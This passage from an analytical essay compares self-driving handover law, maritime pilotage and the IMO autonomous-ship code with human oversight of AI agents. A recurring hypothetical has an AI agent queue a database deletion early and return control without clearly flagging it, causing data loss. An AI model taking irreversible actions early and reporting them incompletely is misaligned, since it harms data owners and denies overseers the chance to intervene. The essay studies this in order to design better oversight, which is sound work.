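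Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). In July the Chamber, a business lobby, asked the court to throw out the verdict and reject any duty on carmakers to fit features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment reversed or, failing that, the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the cap were based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages, the punitive damages would be about $128 million. The cut would not change the division of fault.

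Britain is also trying to prevent the misunderstanding behind such crashes. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car to the public as "self-driving", "autonomous" or "driverless" unless the government has authorised or listed it as able to drive itself. A separate offence will cover other wording likely to mislead people in the same way.

### How well people take over

Making a person responsible when control passes to them is fair only if they can use that control. The Department for Transport points to a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping that gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. The British Act does not specify a number of seconds, and a newer draft UN regulation would let manufacturers choose and justify the period.

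Ten seconds is enough for many drivers but not all. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took control when the car asked, with no deadline. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to nearly 26 seconds. There was no emergency, so some of the slower drivers could presumably have been faster. But these times measure how long drivers took to take control, which a person can do before understanding what is on the road.

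A car may also fail without alerting the driver. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 drivers in a simulator. The car kept to 50 km/h while the drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. In each automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected them, and would have hit them if the driver had done nothing.

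The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering. Under shared control, the driver and the automation applied force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver could feel what the automation was trying to do. Under traded control, only one steered at a time. A light push on the wheel gave the driver full control, and the automation began to take it back after one second without a push.

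| Measure | Traded control compared with shared control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure | Longer, by 1.33 standard deviations |
| Smallest time left before a collision | Shorter, by 0.35 standard deviations |
| Strongest force on the wheel | Higher, by 0.57 standard deviations |
| Smoothness of the car's path | No clear difference |

The large difference in reaction time may come partly from how the researchers measured it. Under shared control, they counted a reaction when the driver's force opposed the automation's. Drivers who were already holding the wheel firmly might have met that condition before they noticed anything wrong. Drivers under traded control also had less time left before a collision. That difference is smaller, but it is better evidence that traded control was more dangerous.

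The drivers were all between 23 and 36 and came from one university's community. The researchers had also told them that the automation might cause a collision. Drivers on an ordinary commute would probably react more slowly. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary and say that neither system is the best available design.

Their comparison also shows a problem for any rule that ties responsibility to control. Shared control may help people notice errors, but it has no moment at which control passes from one party to the other. Traded control has such moments, perhaps too many. In this experiment, a driver who relaxed their hands for a second began to give up control, and it would be absurd for criminal responsibility to shift each time. The British Act avoids this by making responsibility depend on whether an authorised feature is on, and on a formal demand, rather than on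 who is applying more force to the wheel.

### Errors made before the transfer

The simplest form of the control rule gives a bad result in the database case. The engineer had control when the records disappeared, so the engineer would answer for everything, including the agent's decision to queue the deletion early.

The British Act has a better rule for cars. A person who has taken over keeps the immunity if the harm results from something the car did while driving itself. They lose it if the harm also results from their own driving after the transfer and that driving fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. Suppose a car enters a bend much too fast and the person takes over halfway round. The person has committed no offence if no careful driver could have kept the car on the road, but they have committed one if there was room to brake and they accelerated.

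Under this rule, whether the engineer is protected depends on the 90 seconds. The loss resulted from both the agent's early deletion and the release of the queue, so the engineer would be protected only if the release was not careless. It might not have been careless if the summary had described the mismatch as harmless.

Now suppose the deletion had run on a timer, five seconds after the handover. The engineer might have been careless in not reading the summary at once, but that would not have caused the loss, because even a careful engineer could not have read it and stopped the deletion in time.

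The rule is all or nothing, which suits a criminal court, where a defendant is either guilty or not, but is too crude for compensation. If the agent's mistake was serious and the engineer's was minor, a civil court can divide the loss between them, as the Miami jury did.

The Act has no equally explicit rule for the reverse case, in which a person makes an error and then switches the automation on. A driver might do this a moment before a crash, hoping to gain the immunity. The immunity should not cover the careless driving that came first, because the driver was not yet the user-in-charge. Similarly, an engineer who damages a table by hand and then tells the agent to continue should still answer for that damage.

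### Handing over too late

Under the simple control rule, a developer could shift liability to the person by building the machine to give up control just before the harm. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit stopped emergency or roadwork vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than one second before the impact. The rule would treat the driver as in control at impact, whatever the reason Autopilot switched off. The timing does not show that Tesla meant to avoid blame, since a system may well switch off when it finally detects that it cannot handle the situation.

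A minimum transition period removes most of the benefit of handing over control just before a crash. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 31 metres in one second and 313 metres in ten. If it detects a stopped lorry 31 metres ahead and tells the person to take over, the crash happens near the start of a ten-second transition period, while the person still has immunity. Even if the person takes the wheel and brakes as well as anyone could, they are still protected, because the harm results from what the car did earlier.

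The period therefore also sets a standard for the car, which must handle by itself any danger it cannot foresee at least ten seconds ahead. Extending the period to 30 seconds would help drivers who need longer to understand the road. But a car at 70 miles an hour travels more than 900 metres in that time, and it would have to foresee any danger over that distance or handle it without help. Manufacturers have good reason to prefer a short period, which is an argument against letting them choose it alone.

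Without the duty to deal safely with a missed takeover, a manufacturer could also avoid responsibility by issuing a demand in good time, letting the period run out while the person slept, and blaming them for the crash. Under the Act, the person should have stayed awake, but they do not answer for a crash that results from the car's failure to deal safely with the missed takeover.

A manufacturer's cars could still issue transition demands too often. If a car issued one at every shadow, the manufacturer would rarely be responsible for anything difficult, and drivers might start to ignore the demands. The Act's requirements for transition demands do not cover how often a car may issue them. Regulators could refuse to authorise such a car for the roads where it issues too many, and customers would have little reason to buy it.

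NHTSA has accounted for late handovers in its crash statistics by requiring companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This keeps a last-second handover from hiding the automation's part in a crash, but it does not give the driver more time to take over.

A minimum number of seconds would not be enough for an AI agent, because extra time would not help an overseer who does not know what to look for. A comparable rule for agents would start the handover period only once the agent had told the overseer which irreversible actions were pending. The agent would have to hold those actions during that period, and keep holding them if nobody answered. If an agent returned control without mentioning a queued deletion, its developer would still answer for that deletion, however long the overseer had been in charge.

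## How far the comparison between pilots and AI agents holds

Pilots and AI agents both direct work over which somebody else has command. That likeness alone is a weak reason to apply the rules of pilotage to agents, because pilotage also relies on features that agents may lack. The full argument runs as follows:

1. The pilot has skill that the master lacks.
2. The state licenses the pilot and can punish serious mistakes.
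3. The pilot does not depend on the shipowner for work, and so can refuse a risk that would save the owner money.
4. The master watches one ship and can usually act in time.
5. Somebody who can pay stands behind the loss.
6. Together, these features make it reasonable to let an outsider direct the ship while the master keeps command.
7. AI agents and the people around them have the same features, or something that does the same job.
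8. It is therefore reasonable to let an agent direct the work while people keep command.

The pilotage record mostly supports the claims about ships. The doubtful claim is that AI agents share these features.

### Skill and local knowledge

A pilot's skill is narrow and well tested. *Remote Pilotage* (Bouyssou Chen, 2026) describes the usual training: a maritime academy, four or five years at sea as a licensed officer, an apprenticeship, and an examination for a licence that covers only ships below a certain length. Full pilots have several more years of experience. An experienced master who passes an examination on a particular port can get an exemption certificate and enter it without a pilot. The law therefore requires a pilot mainly where the master lacks local knowledge.

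Agents only partly meet this condition, because they often lack local knowledge. An engineer who has looked after a database for years is more like the master with an exemption certificate. An agent's skill can also change overnight if the developer replaces the model behind it. The old model's good record is then weaker evidence of the agent's skill than an examination passed last year is of a pilot's.

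As a substitute, a deployer could use something like the limited licence, starting an agent on small, reversible jobs with a copy of the company's own data and widening its permissions as its record grows. The deployer could repeat some of the tests after each change of model.

### A pilot who directs from the shore

A pilot's skill also depends on being on the ship. This has become clearer as ports consider remote pilotage, in which the pilot guides the ship from the shore. The main attraction is safety, because a pilot boards a ship by climbing a rope ladder between two moving vessels. Bouyssou Chen cites figures suggesting that about two pilots a year die at work worldwide. Bouyssou Chen interviewed ten accident investigators from eight countries. One thought remote pilotage might help Japan, which is short of pilots and has many elderly ones, while another suspected the real motive was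 money.

For *From Ship to Shore*, Sharma, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) interviewed six experienced pilots who were training at a Scandinavian port to pilot ships from shore. One explained that a pilot on board notices immediately when the wind rises, but a pilot on shore needs time to work out what has happened. Data may arrive late, and if the figures look odd, the pilot may not know whether the cause is bad data or their own mistake. One pilot would ask the captain to confirm a doubtful reading before acting on it. Another said that on board he could tell early if a ship was hard to steer and might cause trouble later, and he expected this to be difficult from shore.

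Sharma and colleagues conclude that piloting from the shore becomes more reactive. Their sample of six people was small, although it included every remote pilot the port had at the time. The pilots were also still learning, so some of these difficulties may fade with practice. But even a practiced pilot on shore would have needed sensors on the ship to detect the jerk when the Algoma Verity first touched bottom, or the sound of air rushing from its tanks.

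One investigator told Bouyssou Chen that a remote pilot also loses the help of the lookouts, who can call out a danger directly to a pilot on the bridge. In mining, where people already operate trucks and excavators from a distance, an automation expert thought that smell was the only sense machines could not yet replace. Working remotely seems to be harder with ships. The pilots' association, IMPA, assessed systems that manufacturers had proposed, and its *Report into Remote Pilotage Finds Opportunity* (2025) concluded that key problems stood in the way of trials in compulsory pilotage waters, including shared situational awareness, avoiding collisions and manoeuvring close to other ships. IMPA's members have jobs to protect, but its technical adviser was the ship-safety organisation Lloyd's Register, and it still wants to hold trials. The University of York's *Mapping safe maritime pilotage*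 describes an unfinished study, conducted with IMPA's help, that may show how remote pilotage would change the existing risks.

Countries differ on whether direction from the shore legally counts as pilotage. Portugal's pilotage decree allows it when bad weather makes boarding unsafe, if the master accepts and the port's safety requirements are met. On the Gironde estuary in France, pilots guide ships by radar from the shore, but only in good weather.

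In Australia, Woonings argued in 2010 that directing a ship by radio from shore was not pilotage. New South Wales, for instance, required the master to take the pilot on board before entering a port. A master who followed every radioed direction might still commit an offence by entering without a pilot on board. It was also unclear whether a pilot on shore kept the usual protection against negligence claims. Tasmania's law protected pilots who gave negligent "advice", a word Woonings thought might cover directions from the shore.

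An AI agent shares some of the remote pilot's difficulties in getting information. It knows a database only through the results of its queries and whatever people tell it. At minute 40 in the database case, the agent could not tell whether the copy was incomplete or its own check had gone wrong. Like the pilot who asked the captain, it should have asked for confirmation before anything irreversible happened, or compared its result with that of an independent check.

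The agent has far more direct control, however. A remote pilot can only speak to people on the ship, who may refuse, while an agent usually runs its own commands. A legal test based on the pilot's location would therefore be of little use for software. A better test would be whether the agent can act without a person carrying out its order.

### Licences and punishment

A pilot who makes a serious mistake can lose his licence and livelihood, and the pilot of the Cosco Busan went to prison. An AI agent has no licence or livelihood to lose. A deployer can withdraw its permissions and a developer can retrain it, and both may prevent another accident, but the prospect of these measures gives the agent no reason to be careful beforehand.

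Shipping has begun to try one alternative, which is to certify the whole arrangement. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships that software or people on shore can partly or wholly operate. The code requires a safety certificate for the ship and for each centre on shore from which people operate it. Surveyors inspect both regularly, and again after major changes, which can include software updates. The people at the centre need at least a seafarer's qualifications, with extra training in remote operation. National rules are less advanced. According to the MCA's *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators*, the agency was still working with the industry on British standards for certifying remote operators.

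A similar certificate for an AI agent could cover one kind of task with a stated set of permissions. The developer and the deployer would face the threat of losing it and, unlike the agent, they have money and customers to lose. But developers may update an agent far more often than owners refit a ship. A full inspection after every update would be too slow, and a brief one might miss a new fault. A sensible compromise would be to repeat the full tests only for agents that can take irreversible actions.

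### Independence from the people who profit

Pilots' independence rests on regulation as well as character. In much of the United States, the state sets pilots' fees and limits their number, and shipowners cannot choose among them. Quick quotes a report to the Florida Senate that explains why. A more heavily loaded ship earns its owner more, but it sits deeper and has less water under its keel. If pilots competed for work, a pilot willing to take that ship in would have an advantage over a more cautious colleague.

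Masters do not have this protection. Quick also cites a survey that William Gray of the oil company Exxon presented in 1978. Asked how companies graded masters, 40% of those who answered said mainly on keeping to the schedule. Half reported strong pressure to meet schedules in poor conditions. The figures are old, but they illustrate why a port might want somebody on the bridge whose next job does not depend on the shipowner.

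Independent pilots can still take risks. The pilot of the Cosco Busan sailed in fog that kept six other ships' pilots in port. Fixed fees and limited competition also benefit pilots, whose interests Quick represented. But a pilot who refuses to sail has little reason to fear that the shipowner will hire somebody more willing.

An AI agent has no such distance from the companies that profit from it. The developer builds the agent, sells it and often publishes the main evidence that it is safe. An agent that stopped more often to ask questions might be safer, but customers might find it annoying and choose another. The deployer also wants the work done quickly. Neither company bears all of the loss if the agent deletes an outsider's records. Developers have a commercial reason to avoid public disasters, but that reason is weaker when the harm is small or hard to trace.

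The missing independence could come from a separate program that checks risky actions. An insurer or a regulator could choose the program from another company and pay for it regardless of how many actions it allowed. The program would need to differ enough from the agent not to miss the same errors. It would also need the power to block an action, because a deployer in a hurry could switch off a warning.

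Outside inspection does not guarantee independence either. Under the code for autonomous ships, a government can leave certification to an organisation it recognises. This is usually a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them. Shipowners generally pay its fees. The same problem would arise if developers could choose and pay whoever certified their agents.

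### A master who need not be on board

The code for autonomous ships also separates the master from the ship. IMO adopted the non-mandatory code in May 2026, and governments could apply it from 1 July. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), an executive at the classification society ABS, describes a shift in the industry's attention from fully unmanned ships to ships that people supervise, on board or from the shore.

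The code keeps a human master for every ship, however much of the work software does. The master may be in a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anybody else is. Under the code, the master should:

- be responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, with the means to intervene;
- approve the voyage plan and any change to it, after verifying that it is correct, before the navigation system uses it;
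- receive the ship's alerts at all times, including a warning when conditions call for a departure from the plan;
- be able to take control in an emergency;
- help people in distress at sea when the law requires it.

Several masters may serve during one voyage, but only one at a time. Each should have enough time to understand the situation before accepting responsibility. Only one location should be able to control the ship at any moment, which would prevent a modern form of Lushington's "double authority". Displays on the ship and at the centre should show which location has control.

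Da Luz argues in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that naming a ship's master does not ensure that the master can do the job. The danger is a "capability gap", in which a person is responsible for a task but lacks the information, time, authority or practical means to do it. For example, a master on shore still has a duty to rescue people from the water, but cannot carry it out if the rescue equipment needs a crew and the ship has none aboard. To try to prevent this, the code calls for equipment that works without a crew.

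Supervising from a distance also makes it harder to stay ready to step in. In Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, the Norwegian researcher Stig Ole Johnsen observes that people have to do so "precisely when they are least engaged". His colleague Gunhild Sætren adds that an emergency button is not enough unless the person also has real authority, awareness of the situation and time, which are close to the three conditions for an overseer's fault.

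The code partly addresses this criticism. Under the code, operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take responsibility. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system. But the code gives no figure for how many minutes are ample, and no government has to adopt it. Da Luz therefore wants studies during the coming trial period to include near misses and failed attempts to intervene, as well as voyages that end safely. Under IMO's timetable, a mandatory version would come into force in January 2032.

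Lützhöft and Porathe explain in *Human-Centred Autonomous Shipping* (2024) that people on an ordinary ship can still work the valves by hand when the electronics fail. A ship without a crew also loses this backup. The code's substitute is a fallback state, which the designers choose in advance and the ship enters when it can no longer operate within its limits. This state should not increase the danger, and the ship should be able to stay in it until normal operation resumes.

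The engineer in the database case had a capability gap, because the company had named the engineer as overseer but provided only two lines of information, and the engineer had other work to do. The code's rule on voyage plans would have helped only if the engineer had verified the plan, since a master on shore can also click "approve" after ten seconds. A fallback state would have been more reliable. When the agent found the mismatch, it could have stopped, removed the deletion from the queue and left both copies alone until somebody investigated.

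### One overseer with many agents

Remote control lets one person supervise several ships, which a master on a bridge cannot do. The code for autonomous ships allows a centre to run more than one ship and does not limit the number per person. Each ship needs its own document setting out the staff required to operate it, and adding a second ship to a centre approved for only one may mean reviewing that approval. The displays should sort alerts by ship, so that a busy operator can pass one ship's alerts to a colleague.

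With AI agents the temptation is greater, because starting another costs little. A simple model shows how quickly an overseer can become overloaded. Suppose each agent works for two hours on average before it needs help, and the overseer takes 12 minutes on average to understand and settle each problem, one at a time. Both times vary at random, and an agent that needs help stops until it gets it. With *n* agents, the share of time when the overseer is free is

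P<sub>0</sub> = 1 / Σ [*n*! / (*n* − *k*)!] × 0.1<sup>*k*</sup>, adding up from *k* = 0 to *k* = *n*,

where 0.1 is the 12 minutes divided by the two hours. An agent waits on average 12*n* / (1 − P<sub>0</sub>) − 132 minutes before the overseer turns to its problem.

| Agents per overseer | Share of time the overseer is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | None |
| 5 | 44% | 6 minutes |
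| 10 | 79% | 21 minutes |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 1 hour 48 minutes |

Going from ten agents to twenty makes the wait about five times as long. The times are invented, but delays generally grow slowly while the overseer has plenty of spare time, and very quickly once little is left. A deployer that sees an overseer cope easily with five agents should not assume the same person can manage twenty.

A long wait may do no harm if every agent stops safely. Some mining machines already stop automatically if their remote operator no longer responds, an automation expert told Bouyssou Chen.

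The model counts only the problems that agents report, though. To find an error that an agent has not noticed, the overseer has to read its work, and coding agents can produce text several times faster than people can read it. The overseer may therefore be unable to follow even one agent closely. An agent may also act too fast for the overseer to step in. The master of the Algoma Verity had fifteen minutes between the two groundings, while an agent can delete a table in less than a second.

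Asking the overseer to be more alert cannot solve either problem. Automatic checks can block many dangerous actions as they happen, and holding every irreversible action gives the overseer time to consider it. The deployer should then limit the number of agents so the overseer can investigate each held action properly. Otherwise the holds will become more requests that the overseer approves without reading.

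### Someone who can pay

An agent has no assets of its own to pay for the harm it causes. The code for autonomous ships doesn't solve this because, as da Luz points out, it does not create liability rules. But assets are the easiest of the missing features to replace, because anyone can provide the money, such as the deployer or an insurer. The problem remains when the deployer is poor and uninsured, which is more likely with software than with ships because almost anyone can afford to run an agent.

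### Whether the comparison does more harm than good

Someone could accept all these substitutes and still think the comparison is a mistake. Pilotage divides responsibility between two people who both have duties, can explain their decisions and have something to lose. With an AI agent, there is only one such person. On this view, a company using an agent is using a machine, and the law already has rules for dangerous machines.

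Calling the agent a pilot could then do harm, because it suggests that someone else shares the blame. That would suit the developer and the deployer, much as the compulsory-pilot defence once suited English shipowners. The comparison also makes the overseer look like a ship's master, who commands a crew and can refuse to leave port. An engineer overseeing an agent may have had no say in which agent to use, what permissions it received or how many others to watch at the same time. A court that expected a master's care from that engineer would create the capability gap that da Luz describes.

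The comparison between pilots and AI agents holds only in part. An agent is not a second responsible person, so any rule that relies on a pilot's conscience or fear of punishment fails for agents. But many of the rules rely on neither. Someone who takes over a half-finished job needs to know what is about to happen, whether a person or a program was doing it before. Conflicting orders are dangerous even if one of them comes from software. The International Maritime Organization's code likewise covers both people and programs, defining an "agent" as "a human or software" responsible for performing or supervising control actions. It also calls for designers to set out which functions each agent performs and who supervises them.

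Ordinary rules for machines are also less useful when control changes hands, because an AI agent, unlike a lathe, can choose its next task, summarise its work and return control with a command still waiting to run. Ship pilots and masters have dealt with the human version of this problem for centuries, and the record of their failures shows which information tends to go missing.

This reply is convincing about how to share work, but less so about blame. Under the rule that replaced the compulsory-pilot defence, the victim can claim from the ship's side no matter who was giving the orders. That rule is the useful lesson for compensation, and the older argument about whose servant the pilot was should not be revived. It is fair to hold an overseer to a master's standard of care only if the overseer has a master's powers, including the power to refuse the job, restrict the agent's permissions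 and limit the number of agents. If the engineer in the database case had none of these powers, the company was much closer to being the master than the engineer was.
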